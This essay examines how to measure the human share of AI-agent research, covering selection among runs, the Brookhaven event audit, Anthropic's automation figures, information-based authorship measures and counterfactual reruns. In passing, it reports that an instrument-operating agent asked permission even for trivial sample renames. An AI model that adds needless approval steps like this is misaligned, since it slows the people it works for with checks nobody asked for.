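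His choice of problem also mattered. He picked a calculation he was confident he could do himself, so that he could check every step. He also prepared the plan partly outside Claude Code, by having three models draft outlines and copying text between their websites. A count of the Claude Code transcripts alone would not include that exchange.

Newer models may need less checking than Claude Opus 4.5 did, but a supervisor who reads everything and finds no errors would type even less than Schwartz did.

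Counting supervision events also misses the time spent reading. Nguyen's *Physics Is All You Need?* describes a physicist who supervised a coding agent for 12 working days and 57 sessions while it wrote software for predicting how galaxies cluster. The log lists 15 supervision events, ten of which the agent resolved on its own. Somebody had to follow the work closely enough to notice the other five. The project also had a ready-made test, because the new code had to agree to within about 1% with an established program that did the same calculation.

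### Choosing which result to keep

Once the agents have finished, a person can still direct the project by choosing among their results. Information theory gives a way to measure such a choice. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one run out of N, when each is equally likely to be the one picked, supplies

log₂ N bits

of direction. With eight runs, three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the chosen one (is it in the first four, is it in the first two of those, and so on), so choosing one of eight supplies three bits. The person who chooses doesn't have to write a word to any agent.

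A predictable choice supplies less information. Suppose one run has a 90% chance of being picked, because the other seven usually crash, and those seven share the remaining 10% equally. The average information in the choice, −Σ p log₂ p, is then about 0.75 bits.

Choosing one run out of eight supplies three bits of information. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that printed English carries about one bit per letter, so the choice supplies about as much information as a three-letter word. Converting choices into words and adding them to H would therefore hardly change h. But a choice can have a large practical effect. If one run in ten produces a publishable paper, a person who can recognize such a paper has a 57% chance of finding at least one among eight runs.

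Selecting among runs also lowers h, because every discarded run adds agent text. If the team in the previous section's invented example runs its project eight times from the same instructions and keeps the best result, h falls from 1.2% to 0.16%, even though people have directed the project more.

The AI Scientist-v2, a system that writes machine-learning papers, is a well-documented early case. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) reports that the team submitted three generated papers to a workshop at a major conference, where one scored above the acceptance threshold. The system first proposed about twenty ideas, then about twenty more after the researchers changed its prompt to encourage more practical applications. The researchers picked three of the roughly forty ideas, had the system carry out each one several times from different random starting points, and chose the best manuscript for each.

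There are 9,880 ways to choose three ideas from forty, so that choice supplied up to 13.3 bits of human input. The account doesn't include the number of manuscripts the system wrote per idea. If it wrote eight, choosing one for each of the three ideas supplied at most nine more bits, for a maximum of about 22. The people changed nothing in the chosen manuscripts, so counting the words in the papers would give a human share, h, of zero.

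The team has a serious defence of selecting which papers to submit. *The AI Scientist-v2* compares the selection to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit, and says the aim was to see whether the system could produce at least one paper that would pass review. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) later add, in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, that without the filtering the system would have produced the same papers, along with others, at greater cost.

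This defence is right about who wrote the papers, and it is enough for the modest claim that the system can sometimes produce an acceptable one. It is weaker as a claim about human involvement. One of the selection criteria that Yamada and colleagues list is whether the code correctly implemented the idea, and they also list incorrect implementations among the system's common failures. The people were therefore screening for a mistake that the system often made. If the team had submitted everything, the conference reviewers would have had to do that screening, and they are people too. (Keeping only the best run also distorts any success rate calculated from the published results.)

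The amount of human input in selection depends on whether a person or a fixed rule makes the choice. In autoresearch, the agent keeps or discards each change according to the score, so the human supplies the rule once and adds no bits for any of the 700 experiments. In Station's exploratory tasks, which had no published paper to compare against, Du and Chung made the selection themselves after the agents had stopped writing. They read through the findings, looked for interesting ones, and checked the most promising with further experiments.

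The choice can be among many candidates. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) says that its team generated and evaluated about ten ideas for each starting paper to get one that worked, and mentions another project in which only 21 of about 5,000 ideas led to genuine innovations. Schwartz complains that some demonstrations of automated science "run hundreds or thousands of trials and define the best one as interesting". Choosing one of a thousand supplies only about ten bits, roughly the information in a couple of words, but it can yield an impressive paper from a system that nearly always fails.

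### When leaving this work out is fair

A good argument for ignoring much of this human work is that human researchers also inherit tools, training and questions, and we still consider them autonomous. A doctoral student may get a topic from a supervisor and a microscope from a manufacturer, but nobody subtracts either from the student's share of the thesis.

The argument holds when a team reuses a setup unchanged across many projects. Such a setup can make the agents better at research in general, but it can't contain the answer to a question its makers had not yet considered. The protein-modeling programs the Virtual Lab used are inherited tools in this sense, although the laboratory work was specific to the project.

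Station's Supervisor policy is also nearly task-independent. Du and Chung used the system on five different tasks, and the policy mentions none of their subjects. Some of the reflection prompts include warnings against chasing leaderboard scores, although these tasks had no leaderboard, so the prompts probably date from earlier work. But people prepared the task materials separately for each question. Chung co-wrote the paper whose findings the agents had to rediscover in the planning task, so he knew the answers when he helped set it up, though the team fixed the list of findings to look for before any runs began.

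The argument fails when people tune the setup to the project they report. Karpathy describes the default program.md as deliberately bare, and says it is obvious how one would keep revising it to find the version that gives the fastest research progress. Suppose someone tries 16 versions and reports the run that used the best one. Choosing that version supplies up to four bits of information, and the revisions supply more, because the person makes each one in response to what went wrong before. The only human text in the transcript of the reported run may still be the 18-word opening message.

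The AI Scientist-v2 also used tuned instructions. The writing prompt that Yamada and colleagues reproduce was specific to the workshop. In it, the system was told that the organizers wanted real-world pitfalls and negative or inconclusive results, and the successful paper reported a negative result. Somebody adapted the prompt for this submission, and that work belongs in an account of what people did for the project. It was not improper, since human authors also read a workshop's call for papers.

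The same text can be work on one project and part of the existing setup for later ones. Schwartz put a rule in Claude's standing instructions against phrases such as "this becomes" that skip steps in a calculation. If he wrote the rule in response to errors in this project, it is part of his input to the project, but it becomes more like a laboratory's house rules if he keeps it for the next ten projects.

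Outsiders can't yet tell how much of the diamond laboratory's setup text was general guidance and how much Mansouri and colleagues wrote for this investigation. They have released the software with templates for new projects, but not the prompts they used in the study. They say that the instructions excluded ideas explored in earlier projects, so at least part of the setup drew on previous work.

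## Counting ideas, decisions and corrections instead of words

A word count gives every word in a transcript the same weight. Another way to measure the human's part is to record who proposed each idea in the transcript, who decided on it, and who noticed each mistake. Luthra and colleagues did this in November 2026 for their three X-ray experiments, in which the human wrote under 1% of the tokens.

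### One scientist and five agents

The experiments took place at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, which has a machine that produces intense X-ray beams. The main sample was a thin film of tiny crystal rods. In some places the rods lie flat in layers, and in others they stand upright in a hexagonal pattern. The aim was to map where each arrangement occurs and where one changes to the other.

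One scientist directed a lead agent and four specialist agents over three sessions totaling more than 50 active hours. One specialist operated the instrument, and another analyzed the X-ray images. A third managed the statistical program that picks where on the sample to measure next, and the fourth wrote reports and drew plots as the data came in. The measurements ran in a loop of ordinary programs that passed small text files to each other, so no agent had to send a message for each new position.

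Each session took about two hours to set up, whereas a basic experiment of this kind had previously taken about six hours at the same instrument. Such experiments usually need three experts, for measurement, analysis and optimization.

The transcripts contain 820 messages from the human scientist, about 16 per active hour, and the audit attributes 557 decisions to the scientist. These messages total only about 18,000 tokens. They average about 22 tokens each, or about 16 words, while the lead agent's messages average about 1,600 tokens.

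### How the audit works

Another agent audited the complete transcripts after the sessions. It ran on Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than the Opus 4.8 used by the agents in the experiments.

In the first step of the audit, two model raters with differently worded prompts labeled each message by its main purpose, as an idea, a decision, a finding, a correction, a question, a status report or something else. The raters did not see who had sent the message.

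A long message can contain several contributions, so the audit then split the messages into events. An event is one idea, one decision, one finding or one correction. If an agent writes "the fit fails near the edge, so we could mask the edge or use a longer exposure", that message contains one finding and two ideas. The audit searched for events in two separate passes and kept those found in both. If an event was found in only one pass, two of three further model raters had to confirm it.

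Two of the rules for counting events affect the human's share. When somebody repeats or forwards an idea, the credit stays with whoever raised it first, which avoids the problem that forwarded text causes in a word count. An instruction that nobody has raised before counts as both an idea and a decision.

Next, the audit linked the events. It connected each decision to any earlier idea it took up or finding it relied on, and each correction to the wrong claim and the repair. The transcripts also recorded the agents' edits to program files, with the time and the old and new text, so the audit could connect a decision to the code that carried it out and that code to a later finding. Two out of three raters had to agree on each link. The links form chains that run from an idea through a decision and a code change to a result.

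In one of these chains, the scientist remarked that one measurement seemed to have an extra peak compared with the others. The lead agent agreed and asked the analysis agent to plot the measurement over its neighbors. The analysis agent's first script missed the peak. The agent then looked at the plot as an image, saw roughly where the peak was, and wrote a second script that located it accurately. The peak later guided the search for the edge of a region on the sample. The audit records the scientist's roughly dozen-word remark as the start of a chain that changed what the instrument measured.

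### The human's share under each count

The table gives the human's share of each quantity. For the token row, the software recorded the agents' output tokens, while Luthra and colleagues estimated the human's tokens by dividing the number of characters by four. In the third experiment, the human wrote about 6,000 of 2.56 million tokens.

| What is counted | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
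|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 0.26% | 0.33% | 0.23% |
| Messages | 19% | 16% | 17% |
| All events | 22% | 19% | 20% |
| Ideas proposed | 21% | 20% | 21% |
| Decisions made | 38% | 31% | 35% |
| Decisions on ideas that someone else proposed | 55% | 51% | 51% |
| Messages whose main purpose was an idea | 72% | 58% | 58% |
| Findings first established | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Errors caught | 20% | 9% | 18% |
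| Errors fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The second digit of the token percentages is uncertain because the human totals are rounded to the nearest thousand. The estimate of characters per token matters little, since the shares would still be below 0.5% if the scientist's text had averaged three characters per token.

In the third experiment, the human's share ranges from zero for errors fixed to 58% for messages about ideas, which is about 250 times the human's share of tokens. A team could quote the share of tokens or findings to stress how independent its agents were, or the share of decisions on other participants' ideas to reassure a safety committee.

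The rows show a consistent division of work. The scientist rarely established a finding and almost never fixed anything, but asked most of the questions (52–74% of messages whose main purpose was to ask one) and made about a third of the decisions. The rows on decisions are more relevant to whether people steered the project, while those on findings and fixes are more relevant to who carried it out.

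### Why the human wrote most idea messages but proposed few of the ideas

In the third experiment, the scientist sent about 66 messages mainly to contribute an idea, and the lead agent sent 42. But the audit counted 283 separate ideas from the lead agent and 108 from the scientist.

Most of the lead agent's ideas were in long messages that also served other purposes. If an agent writes a page on the state of the analysis and suggests three next steps at the end, the message counts as a status report and the three ideas go uncounted. The scientist's messages were so short that they usually served only one purpose. Counting messages therefore overstates the human's share of the ideas.

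Counting separate ideas has the opposite bias. A language model asked what to do next will often list several options, and each counts as an idea even if only one can be used. A scientist who rules out the weak options before typing gets credit only for the one they type. The number of ideas can therefore rise with wordiness, although far less steeply than the number of words.

One remedy is to count only the ideas that affected the research. The team eventually adopted 77–82% of the human scientist's ideas, compared with 64–66% of the lead agent's and 52–59% of the specialists'. The scientist's ideas also led to code changes more often (48–61%, compared with 36–45% for the lead agent's). In the third experiment, the scientist proposed 21% of all ideas but 28% of those that the audit could trace through a code change to a finding. The difference was smaller in the first experiment (21% and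 25%) and almost absent in the second (20% and 21%).

In the third experiment, the team adopted 81% of the scientist's ideas and 60% of the agents', but the scientist was also in charge, so the gap may not mean that the scientist had better ideas. Half of the scientist's 108 ideas were instructions, which the audit counts as decided in the same message, compared with 22% of the agents' ideas. If all of these instructions stayed in force, the team adopted 63% of the scientist's remaining ideas and 49% of the agents', which is a smaller gap. Agents may also go along with a suggestion because it comes from the person they work for.

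Counts of ideas also give every idea the same weight, so proposing a new file name counts as much as proposing to steer the whole experiment by the direction of the rods. Most events in the experiments concerned running the system or choosing methods, and only 4–11% concerned the physical interpretation of the sample or data.

### Who decided

The scientist made about a third of all decisions, but just over half of those on ideas that someone else had proposed. The second figure seems like the better test of who was in control, because a supervisor approves or rejects other people's proposals.

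But that figure leaves out every idea that the lead agent both proposed and decided on. The lead agent proposed around half of the ideas that anyone decided on. Someone else must have decided on those of its ideas that remain in the count, and the specialists made few decisions of any kind, so the high human share partly results from how the measure is defined.

The excluded cases are more informative about autonomy. The published counts imply that the lead agent was the first to decide on 53% of its own ideas in the first experiment, 68% in the second and 62% in the third. It did not wait for the scientist on these ideas, but the scientist still made a decision about every five or six minutes of active time, so neither "autonomous" nor "supervised" fully describes the project.

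Between 52% and 62% of the human's decisions took up another participant's idea or relied on another participant's evidence, and most of this input was ideas from the lead agent. If the lead agent suggests changing the noise model and the scientist replies "yes, do it", the idea counts as the agent's in the audit and the decision as the human's. That seems fair, but how much the human contributed depends on whether the scientist thought it over or just agreed, and the transcript is the same either way.

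How often a person decides also depends on how often the agents ask. The agents' standing instructions included rules about which actions needed approval, and Luthra and colleagues noticed that the agent operating the instrument was so cautious that it asked permission even to change a sample's name slightly. Each request can add a human decision. Looser approval rules or a less cautious agent would lower the human's share of decisions, even if the scientist influenced the science just as much.

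### Who caught the errors

The audit found 392 corrections across the three experiments. For each one, it identified, where possible, who introduced the error, who caught it and who fixed it. Between 59% and 68% of the corrections involved at least two participants.

In the third experiment, the scientist asked for a smaller minimum step, the shortest distance allowed between two measured positions. The lead agent checked the setting and correctly reported that it was 0.01 mm, but the setting had no effect. The scientist saw in the writing agent's plot that the measured positions still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. After the scientist pointed this out, the agent responsible for the statistical program found and corrected the fault in the code.

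The human gets no credit for this episode in a count of fixes, but does get credit in the audit for catching the error. This was arguably the hard part, since an agent had already checked and found nothing wrong. The catch also depended on the writing agent's plot, which earns no credit under the three roles of introducing, catching and fixing.

The scientist caught other errors by noticing that the output made no physical sense. In one case, the measurements had drifted toward the hexagonal regions when they were supposed to cover the layered ones. In another, the software had reported rod directions where the data contained no valid peak. The agents more often found problems by reading code and logs.

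The agents also caught 19 of the 21 errors that the scientist introduced. The scientist gave the wrong data folder, for instance, and a value that was off by a factor of ten. In the third experiment, the scientist said that the team had not collected any data yet, and the lead agent pointed to the files on disk. The analysis agent used a calibration measurement to show that the scientist had given an inaccurate distance between the sample and the detector. Human text in a transcript therefore isn't all guidance, and the human's share of the words includes errors as well as good ideas.

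The audit includes only errors that somebody noticed, so it does not show that the agents catch 90% of human mistakes. If the scientist made a bad assumption that no agent questioned, it is not among the 21. Agents' errors that the scientist missed are also absent.

The human's share of the errors caught also depends on how many mistakes the agents make and correct among themselves. It fell from 20% in the first experiment to 9% in the second, mostly because the total caught rose from 87 to 162. The number the scientist caught only fell from 17 to 14. In the second experiment, the lead agent could hold much less text in its working memory, and the software had to condense its earlier conversation 21 times, compared with once or twice in the other sessions. The specialists then corrected many of its statements about their own programs, so the lead agent's limited memory probably made the scientist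 look less involved. Anyone who reports the percentage should also give the absolute counts, which avoid this problem.

### How reliable the labels are

Software records who sent each token or message, so counting them takes no judgment. Counting ideas requires deciding what an idea is. In this audit, models made nearly all of those decisions, and the team checked samples of them against human annotators and two OpenAI models.

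The usual measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the fraction of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the fraction on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. One annotator chose the same main purpose as the audit for 53% of 60 sampled messages. The agreement expected by chance was about 16%, so κ is (0.53 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16), or 0.44. The other annotator's κ was 0.48.

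This is moderate agreement by the usual convention, but the two people agreed with each other at only 0.47. The labels are hard to apply, and the model applied them about as consistently as a third person would have. The sample included 17 messages chosen because the audit's own raters had disagreed about them, so agreement on ordinary messages is probably higher. Many of the disagreements were between neighboring labels such as idea and decision, and κ rose to 0.62 and 0.55 with four broader groups. The human's 58–72% share of idea messages is therefore rather uncertain, since it depends on the idea label.

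The audit and a human annotator agreed better on whether an event was operational or concerned methods and science, with a κ of 0.65 on 86 events. With the full set of type labels, κ dropped to 0.46, about the same as for messages. The higher agreement therefore supports only the broad division between running the equipment and doing the research.

The most important check for the human's share is whether the chains are correct, including who gets credit for each step. A human annotator accepted 18 of 21 correction chains but only 8 of 13 randomly chosen decision chains. With so few decision chains, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 82%. The OpenAI models accepted 84% and 87% of a sample of 450 decision chains. The raters most often rejected the link between a decision and the idea behind it. When Luthra and colleagues kept only the chains that both OpenAI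 models accepted, the share of decisions that drew on another participant fell from 42–52% to 37–46%. The general finding that decisions are shared still holds, but a difference of a few percentage points between two projects would mean very little.

The human annotators were probably two of the paper's authors, since the initials match. They would have known the experiments well, which helps in reading the transcripts, but an independent reader might have annotated the transcripts differently.

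The audit also misses the same things as any other count of the transcript. For example, scientists and language models together had written the agents' background files on X-ray methods, and the audit counts an idea that an agent took from those files as the agent's own.

All of these results come from one scientist using one agent platform at one instrument. Another scientist might type longer messages, approve more without comment, or leave the agents alone for a day. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the programming agent Claude Code from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. This resembles the division of work at Brookhaven. However, most people in those sessions were not running a laboratory,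 and the models have improved since.

Anthropic also found that Claude did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject. If the extra work produces extra text, experts will write a smaller share of the text than beginners on the same kind of task. A low human share could then be a sign of unusually good instructions.

### Code written and work led at Anthropic

The choice between counting text and counting responsibility also matters for whole companies. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic stated that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, a figure LeMagIT used in its headline, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. The two figures are compatible because the first measures how much code Claude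 wrote and the second measures how much of the work it led.

The 90% is a share of output by author, like the agents' share of words in a transcript, and it also depends on what is counted. In earlier figures reported by The Decoder, a news site, Claude had written over 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems. Anthropic's leadership estimated the share at over 90% with scripts and experimental code included. People often use a script once and throw it away, so this is the kind of code they are most likely to leave entirely to an agent.

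Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the company's engineering work, humans supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. It treats research as separate from engineering, and includes in it deciding what experiments to run and which ideas to try next. The share of code that humans write is a poor measure of who makes those decisions.

The amount of code is also a poor guide to the amount of research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa's economic models all imply that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues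 disagree with the modeling, but the estimate is still a useful correction to the eightfold figure.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the different method Anthropic used to produce the 26%. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It organized them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation.

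The grades follow a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task when it can do most of the work from a high-level prompt while people only supervise. The share of work at this level was under 1% in February and about 26% in August. None of the work was fully autonomous. More than 90% was rated "AI collaborates" or above, but a person may still do a large part of a task rated "AI collaborates". This figure is easy to confuse with the 90% figure for code.

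The 26% is closer than the code share to what people usually want to know, but measuring it requires more judgment. A task that a human supervises closely could reasonably be classed as either collaborating or leading. If many tasks were just below the threshold for leading in February, a modest improvement in the models could have moved a large share of the work above it, so the rise from under 1% to 26% doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as independent. As in the audit at Brookhaven, a Claude model graded Claude's work.

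In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access to internal data, partly so that they can monitor these measurements. The evaluators could grade a few hundred of the 15,000 tasks without seeing Claude's answers and report how often they agree with Claude.

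## Measuring how much the human input changed the result

An audit like the one at Brookhaven records who proposed an idea, but not whether the project would have turned out differently without it. The scientist there made about a third of the decisions, but the agents might have made many of the same ones themselves later. Researchers have tried to measure the human's influence on the result by calculating how well the human's input predicts the output, by tracing who set which goals, and by repeating the work with different human input.

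### How well the human's input predicts the output

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, proposed measuring the human's part in bits instead of words. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and the information in a text y is

I(y) = −log₂ p(y)

where p(y) is the probability that the model would write y with no prompt at all. A text that the model would write one time in four carries two bits, and a less likely text carries more. If x is the human's input, the model also assigns a probability p(y|x) to writing y after reading x. The mutual information is the number of bits that the input accounts for:

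I(x;y) = log₂ p(y|x) − log₂ p(y)

and the human's share is I(x;y) / I(y). (Textbooks usually define mutual information as an average over many texts. This is the version for a single input and output.)

Suppose a model with no prompt would write a certain headline once in 4,096 attempts, so the headline carries 12 bits of information. After reading the human's prompt, the model writes it once in eight attempts, which leaves 3 bits unexplained. The prompt accounts for the other 9, so the human's share is 9/12, or 75%. The share would be 100% if the prompt made the headline certain and zero if the prompt were irrelevant. It can also be negative, if the prompt made the headline less likely.

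To test the measure, the team had models produce poems from three amounts of human input: a complete human-written poem to polish, a summary of the key ideas, or the title alone. With Llama-3, one of the strongest open models at the time, the human's share fell in that order. News articles showed the same pattern, with the human's share averaging 85% for polishing, 56% for writing from a summary and 31% for writing from a subject.

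The subjects averaged four words, and the original articles averaged 533. If the model's articles were about as long as the originals, the human's share would be below 1% by word count, compared with 31% by the information measure. Part of that 31% probably comes from the request for a news article, because a model with no prompt could produce any kind of text.

When Xie and colleagues asked for longer texts from the same title, their measure of the human's share fell. They intended this, since a title does account for less of a longer text, but it means that wordy agents lower this measure as well as h.

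A person can supply a large share of the information without that share being important, because bits measure only how hard something was to guess. Suppose a person tells the agents to design nanobodies, when they would otherwise have chosen nanobodies half the time and antibodies the other half. The instruction doubles the probability of the plan that the agents then write, so it supplies one bit, however much of the project follows from the choice. Suppose the person also gives them a random eight-character code of digits and capital letters to label the plan. Each character has 36 possible values and carries about 5.2 bits, so the code supplies about 41 bits.

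Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) showed in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* that arbitrary details can easily distort the measure. They asked models to write news articles from a title and to include eight random codes and made-up measurements. On 30 news items, the codes raised the human's share by 20 points. Giving the model a summary of the article instead of just the title raised it by 17.

The score also depends on which prompt the evaluator has. For the same articles by the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the human's share averaged 85% when the evaluator had the full prompt and 15% when it had the prompt without the codes. Random strings carry several times as much information per token as fluent prose, so with a smaller model, Llama-3.1, eight of them made up about half of the information in a 200-word article.

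Research transcripts are full of strings that are hard to guess and easy to copy, such as file paths, sample numbers and instrument settings. A scientist who pastes in a long list of them would get a large share of the credit. Sometimes that is fair, and Amin and colleagues accept that an identifier may be the real contribution to a lab protocol. But the scientist at Brookhaven who gave the agents the wrong data folder would also have earned credit for as long as they repeated it.

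They also prove a limit on every method that uses only the transcript. A person may have typed a prompt or pasted it from another model, and the transcript looks the same either way. If the true human share is 60% in one case and zero in the other, any single estimate is off by at least 30 percentage points in one of them. A better model can't fix this, but a record of how the person wrote the prompt could.

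*Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026) applies the calculation to single turns in a co-written story, measuring how much each turn helps a model predict the partner's next turn. In a research project, this could show which of the human's messages changed what the agents wrote next. It would miss a message whose effect came much later, such as a rule about which data to exclude from the final analysis.

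### Who set the goals and who filled in the details

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a method for separating the aims of a piece of work from the small choices made along the way. In this method, each goal consists of an outcome and a set of requirements, the smallest conditions that someone could check separately. For a travel plan, the outcome might be a day in Manhattan and one requirement a rest stop after lunch.

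A language model first divides each message in the transcript into actions and labels each action as shaping the goals, carrying them out, or neither. It then lists the requirements, notes who created, revised or deleted each one, and scores how much each action influenced each requirement. A participant's contribution to a requirement r in a given role is the sum

M = Σ s(a, r)

over all the actions a that the participant took in that role, where s(a, r) is the influence score. In manual checks on sampled conversations, the model's labels were over 90% accurate.

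The scores include indirect influence. If an assistant delivers a draft and the user then asks for shorter sections, the user created the requirement, but the draft prompted it. Of 30 sampled requirements that users had created, 60% arose in response to something the assistant had delivered. Counting who first proposed each idea would credit these requirements entirely to the user.

Kim and colleagues applied the method to 638 conversations in which people used chat assistants for programming, data analysis, writing or planning. The assistants did 96–99% of the execution but only 11–26% of the goal shaping. They rarely set the overall outcome but contributed more to the details, creating 33% of the requirements in academic writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. Many of the conversations used GPT-4o-generation models, and newer models may take more initiative.

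In the logs that the team compared, agents that can act on their own created only 5–18% of the requirements, although one would expect them to shape more of the goals than chat assistants do. To find out why, the team ran 288 simulated sessions in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played both the user and the assistant. The assistant contributed 43% of the requirements in the half of the sessions where it had to send a message before each action, and 25% in the other half.

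Kim and colleagues explain that having to write a message gives the assistant a chance to propose plans. That is plausible, but an agent that chooses a statistical test without mentioning it has also made a choice, which an analysis of messages may miss. If so, agents that discuss everything in meetings, as in the Virtual Lab, would get more credit for setting requirements than agents that just write the code, even if both groups made the same choices.

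The human's share of the details also depends on how much the person wants to specify. When the simulated user gave only vague directions, the assistant's share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70%. If a scientist writes "use whatever controls you think are appropriate", the agents' high share of the details reflects the scientist's decision to delegate.

Counting requirements, like counting ideas, gives each one the same weight. In the simulations, the number of requirements in a session had almost no correlation with the quality of the output (−0.002), so a project with a hundred agent-written requirements isn't necessarily better than one with ten.

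Ten participants planned trips with a language model and rated their own contribution before and after seeing the analysis. After seeing it, they lowered their rating of their part in carrying out the work by an average of 1.8 points on a five-point scale. One agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". The displayed scores may have influenced some of them. Still, the result is a reason for caution about forms like the one at Agents4Science, where human co-authors estimated their share of the work from memory.

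People can disagree about what follows from even a good analysis. Two graduate students used the same tool to assess the same student's conversation with a chatbot. They saw broadly similar patterns of use, but one gave the student a score of 0 and the other left the score at 100. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues more generally that a trace can show where an AI system influenced the work, but can't settle whether that influence was legitimate, who deserves credit, or who is responsible if the result causes harm.

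### Running the project again

A more direct test is to rerun the project and change only the human's part. Removing a message shows whether the agents needed it or would have done better without it. Delaying the message shows whether they would have managed on their own in the meantime. At Brookhaven, for example, the scientist noticed that the measured positions still lay on the old grid, and an agent might have noticed the same thing two hours later. Replacing the message with a neutral one such as "carry on" shows whether its content mattered or any prompt would have worked.

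Some published studies already do roughly this. Du and Chung ran a removal test when they compared Station with and without its Supervisor, although they removed standing instructions rather than messages. *Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) examines a museum installation where more than 3,000 visitors wrote 27 stories with a language model. The visitors introduced more new material than the model did, and their additions influenced the direction of the stories more. These patterns were significantly weaker in a simulation where a model replaced the visitors.

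When one human message is removed for a rerun, the later ones may no longer fit. "Yes, do it" makes no sense if the agents have proposed something else. The experimenter can drop all the later human messages too, but this turns the rerun into an unaided run. A person can instead write new replies to the agents, but they may give the missing advice later, and the original scientist would already know how the project turned out. A model can also play the person, as in Kim and colleagues' simulations, but then the result depends on how well it imitates a scientist.

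Computer scientists have a precise definition for the effect of one action in a system with several participants. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, use the total counterfactual effect:

effect = E[Y if the action had been different, given what happened] − Y

Y is the outcome of the actual run, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure, and E is the expected value.

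The main example is a computer simulation in which a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In one run, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10, and the treatment failed (Y = 0). If the clinician had overridden the AI and given drugs that raise blood pressure, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of succeeding, so the effect of that change is 0.82.

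To calculate this, the software works out which random events in the simulation are consistent with what happened. It then changes the one action and replays the patient's treatment with those same events, using 100 samples. A fresh run would have different random events, so it can show only what a change does on average, not what it would have done in that particular case.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also divide the effect by the route it takes. In the sepsis example, about 54% comes from the change in the patient's condition and the other 46% from what the clinician and the AI would have done differently afterwards. The same distinction is useful for research projects, where a scientist's message may fix a fault in the code or make the agents more careful for the rest of the week, and the second effect is easy to overlook.

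The sepsis simulations also show why a team shouldn't add up the effects of separate actions. Among 600 failed treatments, the researchers found 8,728 alternative actions with an effect of at least 0.8, or about 15 per treatment. Each of those 15 changes would probably have led to success by itself, so their effects add up to at least 12, although only one patient's outcome was at stake. Human messages can overlap in the same way. If either of two warnings would have saved an experiment, removing only one makes no difference, so testing each separately would give both an effect of zero.

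This calculation requires a model of how the whole system behaves, plus assumptions about its random events that data from past runs can't confirm. A simulated patient meets these conditions by design, but agents doing open-ended research don't, so a team studying them will usually have to do new runs and compare averages.

### Eight hours alone and five minutes of advice

In May 2026, the company Prolific tried a comparison of this kind with Karpathy's autoresearch program. Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* describes a Claude Opus 4.7 agent that tried to improve a very small language model. The agent trained the model on pairs of answers, one labeled better than the other, to teach it to prefer the better one. After each experiment, the software measured how often the model's preferences matched the labels on pairs held out from training. The untrained model scores 0.500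 by construction.

The agent worked alone for about eight hours and had 50 attempts, five of which failed before it could start. It adjusted learning rates and other settings, and its final recipe scored 0.492, slightly worse than no training. Early in the run, the agent noted that LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, might be worth trying, but it never tried it.

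A researcher then opened a conversation with the same Claude model, gave it the results, and asked it to assess them and propose something the loop had not explored. Claude suggested LoRA and training only on pairs where one answer was clearly better. After that recipe worked, Claude proposed a variant with more added weights. The researcher spent about five minutes on all this.

Prolific then had 305 people compare answers from the resulting models, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They made 1,507 comparisons in total.

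| Training recipe | Automated score | Win rate against the untrained model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 0.464 | 52.7% (44–61%) |
| Final recipe from the loop | 0.492 | 52.1% (43–61%) |
| First recipe from the conversation | 0.628 | 66.4% (58–74%) |
| Second recipe from the conversation | 0.648 | 59.7% (51–68%) |

The first recipe from the conversation won 14 percentage points more often than the loop's final recipe, which is probably a real difference. The second won about 8 points more often, which could easily be chance with this many comparisons. But the second recipe had the best automated score of all, so the measured effect of the conversation depends on the outcome chosen.

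Prolific sells access to human participants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that human judgment matters, but it is open about the study's limits. The study tested one task, with one small model and one run of the loop. The 1,507 comparisons make the win rates fairly precise for these models, but there was only one autonomous run and one conversation, and the intervals in the table don't include variation between runs.

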